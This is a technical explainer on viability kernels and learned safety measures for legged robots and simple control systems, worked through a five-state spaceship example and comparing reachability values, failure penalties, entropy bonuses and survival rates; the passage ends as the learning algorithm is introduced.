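# Learning a safety measure on a physical robot and learning viable sets in simulation

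## What is a viable set, and why is avoiding failure states not enough?

Roboticists call a state unviable when the robot has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing. A falling humanoid robot enters such a state some time before it hits the ground, once no movement can bring it upright again. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this period, built for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom. A small neural network uses the tilt of the pelvis and the motion of the joints to classify the robot as safe or falling. When the network detects a fall, a second controller takes over and cushions the landing. Depending on the training settings, the network detected the fall between 0.29 and 0.70 seconds before impact. Throughout that time the robot has not yet broken a rule such as "do not hit the ground", but the rule can no longer prevent the fall.

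The network's output is an estimate. Meng and colleagues trained it on simulated runs of one walking controller under shoves, slips and sensor faults, and labelled the last moments before each impact as falling. The network learns what the end of a fall looks like under a particular controller, and they had to retrain it when they switched to one with a different gait. Calling a state unviable is a stronger claim because it covers every action open to the robot, and stating it requires a few definitions.

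### States, actions and the viability kernel

A state is a description of the robot at one instant, complete enough to determine what happens next. For a walking robot, this is the positions and velocities of its body and joints. An action is what the controller chooses, such as a motor torque or the angle at which a leg lands. The transition map $T$ takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and gives the next state, $s' = T(s, a)$. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, assume that this map is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Real robots face disturbances such as gusts and slippery floors. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe a robust version, in which safety must hold for every disturbance within a stated bound. This requirement can shrink the set of safe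 states but cannot enlarge it.

The designer has considerable freedom in choosing the failure set, the states that must never occur. In an example from Koolen (2011), *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion*, a person crossing a pond on stepping stones may steady himself with a hand against a tree at the edge, but may not touch the water. A designer who forgot to allow contact with the tree would count many recoverable stumbles as failures.

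The failure set and the transition map determine the viability kernel, which is the largest set of states from which some choice of actions avoids failure for all time. A state that lies in neither the kernel nor the failure set is unviable. No action leads from an unviable state into the kernel. If one did, the robot could take it and then avoid failure forever, so the state would already belong to the kernel.

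A state-action pair $(s, a)$ belongs to the viable set when $T(s, a)$ lies in the viability kernel. The viable set specifies which actions the robot may take in each state that the kernel allows.

A related and more widely used notion is the control-invariant set, a set of states in which the system can always stay by choosing some available action. Wang and colleagues also require that a safe set contain no failure state, because the states of a robot that has crashed and cannot recover also form a control-invariant set. If two control-invariant sets avoid failure, so does their union, and the union is also control-invariant because each state in it has an action that keeps the system in one of the original sets. The union of all such sets is the viability kernel. Many practical methods find a smaller set of this kind, which is just as safe but restricts the robot's movement more. *Run Time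 Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses "viable" as another word for control-invariant, while Heim and colleagues reserve "viable set" for a set of state-action pairs.

The kernel comes from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin pioneered to describe systems, such as economies and evolving species, that keep going without settling at an equilibrium. Heim (2019), in the doctoral thesis *Viability in State-Action Space*, applied the kernel to pairs of states and actions. Legged robots also fit Aubin's description. Wieber (2008), in *Viability and Predictive Control for Safe Locomotion*, argued that avoiding a fall is a problem of viability rather than Lyapunov stability, the classical notion that a system stays close to an equilibrium. A robot that hops erratically but never falls is viable, even though it has no equilibrium to stay close to.

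### A spaceship with five states

Heim and colleagues illustrate these sets with a toy example of a spaceship hovering under gravity that grows stronger near the ground. A version with five states is small enough to solve by hand. State 1 is the highest, and state 5, the crash, is the only state in the failure set. At each step the ship fires its thrusters at level 0, 1 or 2, and the table gives the next state.

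| State | Thrust 0 | Thrust 1 | Thrust 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 (crash) | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 (crash) | 5 (crash) | 5 (crash) |

To find the kernel, start with every state that has not failed and repeatedly strike out the states that have no surviving action, meaning no action that leads to a state still on the list. With $S$ for all states and $S_F$ for the failure set:

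$$K_0 = S \setminus S_F, \qquad K_{i+1} = \{\, s \in K_i : T(s,a) \in K_i \text{ for some } a \,\}$$

The list begins as {1, 2, 3, 4}. The first round removes state 4 because all three thrusts from it crash the ship. State 3 stays because thrust 1 leads to state 4 and thrust 2 leads back to state 3, and both states were on the list when the round began. In the second round, thrust 1 no longer counts because state 4 is off the list, but thrust 2 still keeps the ship in state 3. No more states are removed, so the viability kernel is {1, 2, 3}. The procedure works because after $i$ rounds the list holds exactly the states from which the ship can avoid crashing for at least $i$ steps.

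Seven of the twelve pairs in the table are viable. In states 1 and 2 the ship may use any thrust, which gives (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2). In state 3 only (3, 2) is viable. Heim and colleagues based their safety measure on the number of viable actions in each state, which here is 3, 3, 1 and 0 for states 1 to 4.

The pair (3, 1) shows why avoiding failure states is not enough. A controller that forbids only actions that lead straight to a crash would rule out thrust 0 in state 3 but permit thrust 1. With thrust 1, the ship sinks to state 4 undamaged, then crashes on the next step whatever it does. If the controller picked at random between the two thrusts it permits, each step in state 3 would have a 50% chance of making a crash unavoidable, and the chance of avoiding that for ten steps would be 1 in 1,024. An action that breaks no constraint now can still lead to a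 state from which a catastrophic failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

Looking further ahead helps if one knows how far to look. Two steps are enough for the spaceship. For any system with finitely many states, Heim and colleagues prove that a run starting in an unviable state can last no more steps than there are unviable states. If the run revisited a state, the robot could repeat the same loop forever without failing, so the starting state would be viable. This bound is no practical help on a real robot, where the state space is divided into millions of cells.

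Even in very simple models of running, a runner can take several steps after a fall has become unavoidable. *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) simulates a point mass bouncing on a springy leg. The state is the height at the top of each hop, expressed as the share of total energy that is potential energy, and the action is the angle at which the leg lands, from 0 to 30 degrees. The viability kernel runs from 0.675 to 1. Below 0.675, every available angle leads to either an immediate fall or a lower hop, so the runner can take several steps, each lower than the last, before it falls. Someone who watched only for falls would count those steps as successes.

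The point of no return comes earlier or later depending on the machine, its speed and the obstacle. Wang and colleagues use the running example of a car with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second and an acceleration limit of 1 metre per second squared on a small race track. The failure set includes leaving the track, and the track boundary is the same at every speed, but the region from which the car can still stay on the track shrinks inward as the speed rises. At full braking, the car needs about 1.1 metres to slow from its top speed to 0.1 metres per second, in a workspace of 6 by 4 metres.

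### Staying safe and reaching a target

Engineers often compute a set similar to the kernel, called the back-reachable set. It contains every state from which the robot can reach a chosen target, such as standing still, in finite time. In the spaceship example, the set depends on the target. If the target is state 1, the set is {1, 2}, because a ship in state 3 can hover forever but cannot climb. If the target is state 3, the set is {1, 2, 3}, the same as the kernel. Heim's thesis says the back-reachable set always lies inside the kernel, on the ground that reaching the target implies avoiding failure, but this holds only if the system can stay safe at the target. If the target is state 4, the set is {1, 2, 3, 4}, even though a ship in state 4 is certain to crash.

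Obstacles can also make the two sets differ. Heim and colleagues mention a walking robot that can stay on its feet indefinitely but cannot reach its destination because the path is blocked.

For legged machines, being able to reach a target, such as a standstill, is often a good substitute for viability. Koolen works with the states from which a robot can come to a stop within a given number of steps. This condition is stricter than viability, and Koolen expects it to be easier to compute. Zaytsev, Wolfslag and Ruina (2018), in *The Boundaries of Walking Stability*, found that in simple walking models a robot that can avoid falling can usually also reach the target in two steps. The substitution fails for the race car, because its designers set a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second, which makes stopping a failure. The car can keep driving from many states but cannot safely come to rest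 from any of them.

### Gaussian processes, critics and safety filters

Striking out states by hand required the complete transition table. If the table is unavailable or too large to search, the viable set has to be learned from data, mostly with a few standard tools.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. It starts from a prior, which gives an expected value at each point and an assumption about how strongly the values at neighbouring points are correlated. Each measurement then moves the prediction towards the data, strongly at nearby points and hardly at all at distant ones. If the prior has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere, and a single noise-free measurement gives $y$, then the prediction at a point whose value has correlation $\rho$ with the measured one is $m + \rho(y - m)$, with variance $\sigma^2(1 - \rho^2)$. The variance falls to 19% of its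 prior value when $\rho = 0.9$, but only to 99% when $\rho = 0.1$. A parameter called the length scale sets how quickly $\rho$ drops with distance. If the unknown function is the safety of an action, the variance shows which untried actions would be the most informative. The usual priors assume that the function is smooth, so their predictions can be badly wrong near an abrupt drop in its value.

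Reinforcement learning is a way of finding out by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. The rule that picks the actions is the policy. A value function estimates the total future reward from a state, and a Q-function does the same for a state-action pair. Both rest on the Bellman equation, in which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action that can follow it:

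$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Heim explains that state-action pairs suit a learner without a model because it can discover the reward for a transition only by making it, so keeping records by state and action together is convenient. Many methods train two networks together, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates their value and so shows in which direction to improve the actor. Meng and colleagues trained their soft-landing controller this way. Their critic received quantities from the simulator, including the robot's global position and velocity, that the actor does not have on the real robot. A safety critic has the same form, but it scores how safe an action is, taking its consequences into account.

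A safety filter sits between a controller and the motors. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the filter has a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for stepping in when the check fails. A filter for the spaceship would allow every thrust in states 1 and 2, but in state 3 it would replace any other thrust with thrust 2. Some filters switch to the fallback outright, which interferes least often but can make the motion jerky if the controller keeps pushing the system against the boundary. Others compute the safe action closest to the proposed one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the filter is independent of the policy it supervises, so an engineer can use it with a controller that is still learning. The filter guarantees safety only if the system starts inside the control-invariant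 set that the fallback policy maintains and the monitor rejects every action that leads out of that set. A monitor that checks only whether the next state is in the failure set would wrongly allow thrust 1 in state 3.

Once it has the viable set, such a filter needs no model of the robot, because it can look up the proposed pair directly. Heim's thesis describes two ways to learn the set. One is to learn from trials on the physical robot, where the transition map is unknown and every failure risks damage and requires a reset. The other is to learn an approximate viable set in a simulator, for systems with too many state variables for an exhaustive grid search. The simulated robot can fall as often as the computing budget allows, but the learned set approximates the viable set of the simulator's transition map, and the physical robot's viable set may differ.

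## What does the safety measure record, and how does it differ from other safety functions?

Some robots are easier to control than others, but the difference is hard to quantify before anyone has written a controller. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, used viable sets of state-action pairs to make that comparison. Earlier studies of simple running machines had mostly looked for gaits that repeat by themselves. They then mapped the basin of attraction, the set of states from which the machine settles back into such a gait without any control. The viable set instead covers every controller that never lets the robot fail, because such a controller can choose only pairs in the set.

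Heim and Spröwitz compared two simulated legs for a runner. One was straight, with an ordinary spring. The other had a knee with a rotational spring, so its effective stiffness changed as it bent. Both legs had the same viability kernel, so comparing safe states alone would have shown no difference, but the jointed leg's viable set was 36% larger.

They then added errors to the landing angle and computed how much error a controller could tolerate without the robot ever falling. The limit was 10.75 degrees either way for the straight leg and 20 degrees for the jointed leg. This limit rose by 86% while the viable set grew by 36%, so the size of the set is only a rough guide to robustness. In a second test, they tuned four stiffness settings of a simulated one-legged robot to make its viable set as large as possible. The viable share of state-action pairs rose from 0.08 to 0.23, and the kernel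 again hardly changed.

### Counting viable actions

The size of the viable set is one number for a whole design. To get the safety measure, Heim and colleagues take the size separately for each state. With $K$ for the viability kernel, the measure of a state is

$$\Lambda(s) = |\{\, a : T(s,a) \in K \,\}|$$

The bars stand for the number of actions if the robot has a finite list of them, and for a length, area or volume if the actions vary continuously. For a runner that chooses a landing angle, $\Lambda$ is a number of degrees. The measure of a state-action pair is the measure of the state it leads to:

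$$\Lambda_Q(s,a) = \Lambda(T(s,a))$$

For the spaceship with five states, the two measures are as follows.

| State | $\Lambda$ | $\Lambda_Q$, thrust 0 | $\Lambda_Q$, thrust 1 | $\Lambda_Q$, thrust 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In state 2, thrusts 0 and 1 are both viable, so the viable set does not distinguish between them. The measure assigns 1 to thrust 0 and 3 to thrust 1, because thrust 0 drops the ship into state 3, where fewer thrusts are viable.

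The viable state-action pairs are those with a positive $\Lambda_Q$, and the number of positive entries in a state's row is its $\Lambda$. A learner that stores $\Lambda_Q$ therefore needs no transition map. Heim and colleagues estimate $\Lambda_Q$ from trials.

The measure doesn't record how the viable actions are arranged. Suppose a runner has ten degrees of viable landing angles. If they form one block, a controller that aims for the middle can miss by five degrees either way and still land safely, but if they form five separate two-degree windows, the margin is only one degree. The measure also depends on how the designer describes the actions. Listing thrust 2 twice under different names would raise $\Lambda(3)$ from 1 to 2 without making the ship any safer. Comparing states of one robot is therefore more meaningful than comparing robots with different kinds of action.

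### Can a robot stay above a chosen level?

Heim and colleagues define safe level sets for designers who expect disturbances and may want the robot to keep more than the minimum number of viable actions available. The level set $S_\lambda$ contains the states with $\Lambda(s) > \lambda$, and $Q_\lambda$ contains the pairs with $\Lambda_Q(s,a) > \lambda$. For the spaceship, $S_0$ is the kernel {1, 2, 3} and $Q_0$ is the viable set of seven pairs. For $\lambda = 2$, $S_2$ is {1, 2}, and $Q_2$ has five pairs because (2, 0) and (3, 2) drop out.

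Heim and colleagues state that a system that picks its actions from $Q_\lambda$ can keep its safety above $\lambda$ indefinitely. This is true for $\lambda = 0$ when the robot has a finite list of actions. A state with a positive count has an action that leads into the kernel, where every state has at least one viable action, so the next count is also positive.

The claim can fail above level zero. Suppose state A has three actions that all lead to state B, and B has one action that stays at B and two that lead to failure. Then $\Lambda(A) = 3$ and $\Lambda(B) = 1$. Any action that leads to A belongs to $Q_2$, since A has more than two viable actions. But from A the robot has to move to B, where it has only one. The robot can avoid failure by staying at B, but it cannot stay above level 2 for one more step.

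With continuous actions, a state can lie in the viability kernel and still have a safety measure of zero. This happens, for example, when exactly one landing angle keeps a runner viable, because a single angle has zero length.

The claim holds if the level set is control-invariant. The spaceship meets this condition at level 2 because it can hover in states 1 and 2. Where the condition fails, applying the striking-out procedure that produced the kernel to $S_\lambda$ repairs the level set. In the example with A and B, this removes A and leaves an empty set at level 2.

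Even a repaired level set guarantees only that a good action exists, and a robot with imprecise actuators may not carry out the action it chose. The robust sets of Heim and Spröwitz account for errors of bounded size. A state-action pair belongs to one of these sets only if every action within the error bound leads back to a state from which the robot can again choose robustly. These sets support a guarantee for noisy actions, which a high value of $\Lambda$ alone does not.

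### The reachability value function

The reachability value function records how close to failure the robot will have to come. It starts from a safety margin, a signed distance that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. The value of a state is the smallest margin the robot will ever meet if it acts as safely as possible. This is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next state onwards, so the function satisfies

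$$V(s) = \min\Big(\text{margin}(s),\ \max_a V(T(s,a))\Big)$$

Suppose the spaceship's margin is 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 in states 1 to 5. The ship can hover in each of the first three states, so their values equal their margins. State 4 has a positive margin but a value of −0.5, because the ship is about to crash. The states with positive value are the viability kernel.

From any state $s$, some action leads to a state with a value of at least $V(s)$, so a robot that starts above a given level of this function can stay above it. In the example with A and B, the value of A cannot exceed the value of B, so it already reflects the coming bottleneck.

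The same equation can repair the safety measure if $\Lambda$ takes the place of the margin:

$$W(s) = \min\Big(\Lambda(s),\ \max_a W(T(s,a))\Big)$$

The new function $W$ is the largest number of viable actions that the robot can keep available at every step from now on. It equals 1 for state A, and 3, 3, 1 and 0 for the first four states of the spaceship. The striking-out procedure produces the level sets of $W$.

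Both equations have more than one solution. In state 3 of the spaceship, any $V$ between −0.5 and 1.5 satisfies the first equation, because the best action leads back to the same state. The correct solution is the largest, and applying the equation repeatedly reaches it if the starting guess is the margin. Methods that train the function from data usually add a discount factor so that only one solution remains.

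With disturbances, the function takes the worst case over them as well:

$$V(s) = \min\Big(\text{margin}(s),\ \max_a \min_d V(T(s,a,d))\Big)$$

Here $d$ is any disturbance within the stated bound, and the robot must choose its action before it knows $d$. Action errors count as disturbances, so this version also covers noisy actions if the designer can bound the noise.

This approach requires someone to design the margin. For a system with finitely many states, any margin with the correct signs gives the same kernel, but the values inside the kernel depend on the designer's choice. A walking robot's margin might be the height of its hips or the tilt of its body, and the two could rank the same states differently. Heim and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier safe-learning methods, whose safety functions were quantities such as the temperature of an engine or the slope under a rover.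 In their view, such functions only indicate what might cause a failure, and designers often make them more cautious than necessary. The safety measure doesn't need a margin, because the failure set and the robot's dynamics determine it once the designer has fixed the actions.

### When does a penalty for failing make a controller safe?

Engineers who use reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty from the reward when the robot fails, and choose its size by trial and error. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which such a penalty is enough to make the optimal controller safe. In the paper, a controller's score is its total discounted reward minus $p\gamma^{t_f}$, where $p$ is the penalty, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $t_f$ the number of steps until failure. A controller that never fails receives no penalty. The paper calls a value function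 safe if every controller that achieves it avoids failure from every state in the kernel and earns as much reward as any safe controller could.

They prove that there is a finite threshold $p^*$ above which every penalty gives a safe value function. The proof requires deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and a limit $T_f$ on how long the robot can survive outside the kernel. In discrete time the threshold is

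$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{QU} - R_{QV}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets bounds the reward the robot could collect on its way to failure, where $R_U$ is the highest reward available outside the kernel. The second term compares the highest reward for an unviable pair, $R_{QU}$, with the lowest for a viable one, $R_{QV}$. The last term, $V_{\min}$, is the least reward that an optimal safe controller collects from any starting state in the kernel.

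The factor in front comes from discounting. Suppose the spaceship earns a reward of 1 for visiting state 4 and nothing elsewhere. From state 3 it can hover for a total of 0, or use thrust 1, collect the reward after one step and crash after two. The second plan scores $\gamma - p\gamma^2$, so hovering is better if $p > 1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty just above 1.11 is enough. The general formula gives 3.35, which is higher than necessary.

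If the crash came ten steps after the photograph, the penalty would have to exceed $1/\gamma^{10}$, which is about 2.9 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,024 for $\gamma = 0.5$. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay, and it grows faster when $\gamma$ is smaller because the controller gives less weight to later crashes.

Looking further ahead does not always lower the threshold. If staying safe brings negative reward at every step, a far-sighted controller adds it up, and crashing early can give a higher total. Massiani and colleagues also tested several reward functions on a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with $\gamma = 0.6$. When they rewarded it for being near the right altitude, whatever its speed, they needed a penalty of 111 for a reward of 1. When they gave it negative reward for moving fast and for using its thruster, they needed 136.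 With no task reward, any positive penalty worked, and the states with a value of zero were the viability kernel.

In continuous time, the proof does not cover models with smooth dynamics, because a robot that starts just outside the kernel of such a model can survive for an arbitrarily long time. Massiani and colleagues respond that the smooth model is inaccurate here, since real machines do fail within a bounded time. They leave open whether the result holds when a neural network approximates the value function, because training on unsafe states can then change the values of safe ones.

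Penalties also work poorly when the designer accepts a small chance of failure. In one of their examples, a controller can stay and earn nothing, or leave, earn a reward of 1 and fail. The permitted risk allows it to leave with probability at most 10%. Only a penalty of 10 makes leaving 10% of the time optimal, but at that penalty every other probability of leaving, including 100%, scores equally well.

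Level sets of a safe value function share a weakness with those of the safety measure. Massiani and colleagues point out that if the threshold is too high, the robot may be unable to stay within the resulting subset of the kernel.

### Policies that keep their options open

The safety measure counts the viable actions at one moment. In the example with A and B, a high count didn't help because the choice was gone one step later. Finding a policy that preserves choice over time requires adding up the viable actions along its whole path, and a common technique in reinforcement learning does something close to this.

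The technique rewards a policy for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln n$ if it chooses evenly among $n$. Engineers mostly use it to encourage exploration. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, point out what happens when the policy must also be safe. It can then spread its probability over viable actions only, so its entropy in state $s$ is at most $\ln \Lambda(s)$. The policy maximises

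$$\text{expected discounted reward} + \alpha \times \text{expected discounted entropy}$$

where $\alpha$, the temperature, sets how much entropy counts. Such a policy tends to avoid states with few viable actions, and also the states that lead to them.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the greatest total entropy available from state A is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, because B offers no choice afterwards. A state with three actions that all lead back to itself has the same safety measure, 3, but a total of about 11. On the spaceship, a policy that maximises entropy alone chooses thrust 0 in state 2 only about once in 10,000 times. This thrust is viable, but after it the ship could never leave state 3 without crashing.

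Massiani and colleagues tested whether this preference helps against noisy actions. They trained a simulated pendulum without noise and rewarded it for leaning towards 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to stop it falling. Leaning past 90 degrees counted as failure. Policies trained at a higher temperature kept the pendulum closer to upright. They then added random errors to the actions and ran each policy for 100 episodes, always taking its most probable action. Policies trained at higher temperatures withstood larger errors. A simulated hopping robot gave the same result, but it hopped more slowly at high temperatures, and in some training runs it learned to stand still. The evidence for a link between entropy and resistance to noise is experimental, and Massiani and colleagues have not proved it.

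Entropy also weakens the guarantee from *Safe Value Functions*. A policy with an entropy bonus gives every action some probability, including unviable ones, so no finite penalty makes it fully safe. But a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unviable action below any chosen limit. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action is always viable, and a robot that always takes it is safe. The penalty has to rise with the temperature, because a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty.

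### Survival when failure is only a matter of time

If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, every state leads to failure sooner or later. The viability kernel is then empty, and every state has a safety measure of zero. Jang, Park and colleagues, in *EigenSafe*, therefore assess a robot by how quickly its chance of survival shrinks. For a given policy, let $Z(t,s)$ be the probability that a robot starting in $s$ has not failed after $t$ steps. To survive $t+1$ steps, it must survive $t$ steps from wherever the first step takes it:

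$$Z(t+1, s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Z(t, s')\,]$$

Applying the same averaging operation again and again makes one pattern dominate, as happens when one multiplies a vector repeatedly by a matrix. After many steps,

$$Z(t,s) \approx c\,\varphi(s)\,\kappa^t$$

where $c$ is a constant. The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, is the dominant eigenvalue of the operation and gives the rate of survival per step. The function $\varphi$ is its eigenfunction and ranks the states by their relative safety. A version for state-action pairs ranks actions in the same way. If $\kappa = 0.9$, the chance of survival falls by about nine tenths every 22 steps.

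The spaceship controller that picks at random between thrusts 1 and 2 in state 3 has a $2 \times 0.5^t$ chance of surviving $t$ steps from there, for $t \geq 1$, so $\kappa = 0.5$. State 4 has $\varphi = 0$. A controller that always used thrust 2 would have $\kappa = 1$ from state 3. The safety measure of state 3 is 1 in both cases because it depends on the actions available, not the ones the controller takes.

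This dependence on the policy is useful for assessing or improving a particular controller, but it is a drawback when comparing robot designs. Heim raised a related objection to an older metric for walking robots, the average time until the first fall, which engineers have to recompute whenever the disturbances change. They have to recompute $\kappa$ then too. The proof that a single rate applies to every starting state also assumes that the robot could, by chance, get from any state that has not failed to any other. The spaceship breaks this assumption, since state 4 leads only to a crash.

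Jang and colleagues tested the method on a physical robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without a spill or a collision. They trained the safety score on 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures. At each step a learned policy proposed 50 actions, and the robot took the one at a preset rank by safety score. Over 20 trials per setting, taking the action with the tenth-highest score worked best, and it beat a policy trained only on the successful demonstrations. Taking the top-scoring action worked less well, because the highest scores tended to go to actions unlike those in the training data, where the score was unreliable. In one failed run that did not use the score to choose actions, the score dropped when the arm gripped the bowl badly, before any almonds spilled.

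### Choosing a function

The table compares four of these functions on the spaceship. The third column assumes no task reward and a penalty of 1, and the last two use $\gamma = 0.9$.

| State | Safety measure | Reachability value | Penalised value | Greatest total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 | no safe policy |

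The penalised value is the same throughout the kernel and varies only among the doomed states, depending on how soon they fail. The safety measure is instead zero for every doomed state and varies inside the kernel. The reachability value falls steadily from state 1 to state 3, although the real loss of choice comes only at state 3.

The safety measure and the entropy bonus suit noisy actions because both favour states where a wrong action is less likely to be fatal. Neither guarantees safety under noise, so robust sets are the better choice when an engineer needs a guarantee and knows how large the errors can be. The worst-case reachability value fits best for outside disturbances with a known bound. If the disturbances are random and have no useful bound, survival probability still separates good states from bad ones.

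Only the reachability value requires a hand-designed margin. A penalised value function requires a penalty and, if the robot has a task, a reward. Survival probability requires a policy and, when the robot learns it from data, examples of failure. To learn the safety measure from trials, the robot must observe its state and receive a yes-or-no signal of failure.

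## How is the measure learned by trial, and how many failures does that cost?

After each trial, the robot observes its next state and whether it has failed. If it has failed, the safety measure of the state-action pair it tried is zero. If it has not, the pair's measure is the number of viable actions in the next state, and the robot does not know that number either. Heim and colleagues use the current estimate in its place. With a hat marking estimated quantities, the update after trying action $a$ in state $s$ is

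$$\hat\Lambda_Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the robot failed} \\ \hat\Lambda(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat\Lambda(s')$ is the number of actions in the next state whose estimates are positive. Like the Bellman equation, the rule computes the estimate for one step from estimates for the next. Only a failure gives a value that is certain to be correct, so the zeros have to spread backwards from failures.

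### Filling in the spaceship's table

Suppose a learner knows nothing about the five-state spaceship and sets all 12 entries of its table to 3. This assumes that every thrust leads to a state with three viable thrusts. In fact, thrust 0 in state 3 and all three thrusts in state 4 crash the ship directly. Only a crash can set those four entries to zero, so the learner needs at least four crashes to complete the table.

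The pair (3, 1) is also unviable, but it takes the ship to state 4 undamaged. Its entry drops to zero only if the learner tries it after all three thrusts in state 4 have crashed the ship. A learner that tries the pair earlier has to try it again after those crashes. In the table below, the ship begins each flight in state 3.

| Flight | Thrusts used | Entry for (3, 1) after the flight | Thrusts in state 4 still counted as viable |
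|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, then 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, then 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, then 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, then any | 0 | 0 |

All five flights end in a crash. The fifth only corrects the entry for (3, 1), and it crashes because the ship ends up in state 4 again. A learner that also recorded which state each pair led to could skip that flight and recompute the entry from the row for state 4.

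Two viable entries are still too high. The pairs (3, 2) and (2, 0) both lead to state 3, where only one thrust is viable, so both entries should be 1. The learner can correct them by trying each pair once more, without crashing. But after (2, 0) the ship is stuck in state 3, so someone has to lift it back before it can practise higher up.

The result also depends on the starting values. If every entry began at 0, the table would never change. Hovering in state 1 would lead back to a state with no thrusts counted as viable, so the learner would record another 0. Even a single wrong 0 can be permanent. If only (3, 2) started at 0, the learner would discover that the other two thrusts in state 3 are unviable and then count no viable thrusts there. It would record 0 again each time it tried thrust 2, and it would end up with the kernel {1, 2}, which is safe to stay in but too small.

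### Why the estimates converge

Heim and colleagues prove that the estimate for every unviable state-action pair converges to zero if the robot has finitely many states and actions and keeps sampling all the pairs at random indefinitely. The proof sorts the unviable states by how long the robot can avoid failure from each one, which is always a finite time.

From a state with length 1, every action fails at once. After the learner has tried each of these actions, their entries are all zero, and so is the estimated measure of the state. From a state with length 2, every action leads either to failure or to a state with length 1, so the learner records zeros the next time it tries these actions. The same reasoning applies to each greater length, up to the longest run. The entries for pairs that lead from the viability kernel into an unviable state, such as (3, 1) for the spaceship, become zero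 last.

For the viable pairs, the learner needs an optimistic start, with initial estimates at least as high as the true values. Every viable pair leads to a state that has a viable action. If all viable pairs start with positive entries, the learner always counts at least one viable action after a viable pair, so it never records a false zero. Once the unviable entries have reached zero, each count is correct, and one more trial of each viable pair completes the table.

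Meeting both conditions makes a robot fail many times, and Heim and colleagues call them impractical. An optimistic learner treats dangerous actions as safe until it has tried them. Random sampling also repeats failures from which the learner can learn nothing more. On the spaceship, a learner that samples pairs at random crashes 8.3 times on average by the time it has seen each of the four crashing pairs once. The minimum number of failures also grows with the size of the table. If a robot has 100 states and 100 actions, and a tenth of the pairs fail directly, the learner needs at least 1,000 failures.

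### Replacing the table with a Gaussian process

A table stores a separate estimate for each state-action pair, so a crash at one landing angle doesn't change the estimate for an angle half a degree away. Heim and colleagues therefore model $\Lambda_Q$ with a Gaussian process, which uses each result to update the estimates for nearby states and actions as well. Gaussian processes are also common in safe Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for tuning controllers, but those methods assume the robot can measure a safety value at every trial. In Heim and colleagues' method, the robot has to estimate that value from its own model, except when it fails.

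For each pair, the Gaussian process gives a normal distribution over the value of the safety measure. The distribution extends below zero, but the measure cannot be negative. Heim and colleagues therefore treat the probability below zero as the probability that the measure is exactly zero, meaning that the pair is unviable.

They then derive two sets of pairs from the model. The optimistic set is for updating the estimates, and the cautious set is for choosing actions:

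$$\hat Q_{\text{opt}} = \{(s,a) : P(\Lambda_Q(s,a) > 0) > \gamma_{\text{opt}}\}$$

$$\hat Q_{\text{caut}} = \{(s,a) : P(\Lambda_Q(s,a) > \lambda_{\text{caut}}) > \gamma_{\text{caut}}\}$$

The thresholds $\gamma_{\text{opt}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{caut}}$ are probabilities, unrelated to the discount factor, and $\lambda_{\text{caut}}$ is a minimum level of safety. If $\gamma_{\text{caut}}$ is at least as large as $\gamma_{\text{opt}}$, the cautious set lies inside the optimistic one.

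If the learner used only one set, a strict set would avoid failures but undercount the viable actions in each state, and it could record false zeros. A generous set would avoid false zeros but cause the robot to fail more often.

The cautious set can grow simply because the model becomes more certain. For example, if the designer has chosen $\gamma_{\text{opt}} = 0.6$, $\gamma_{\text{caut}} = 0.8$ and $\lambda_{\text{caut}} = 0.3$, a pair with a predicted mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 belongs to the optimistic set but not the cautious set. Zero lies two standard deviations below the mean, so the probability that the measure is positive is 97.7%. The level 0.3 lies only half a standard deviation below the mean, so the probability of exceeding it is 69.1%, which is too low for the cautious set. If nearby trials reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 and leave the mean unchanged,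 the probability of exceeding 0.3 rises to 84.1%, and the robot may try the pair.

Each round of the algorithm has five steps.

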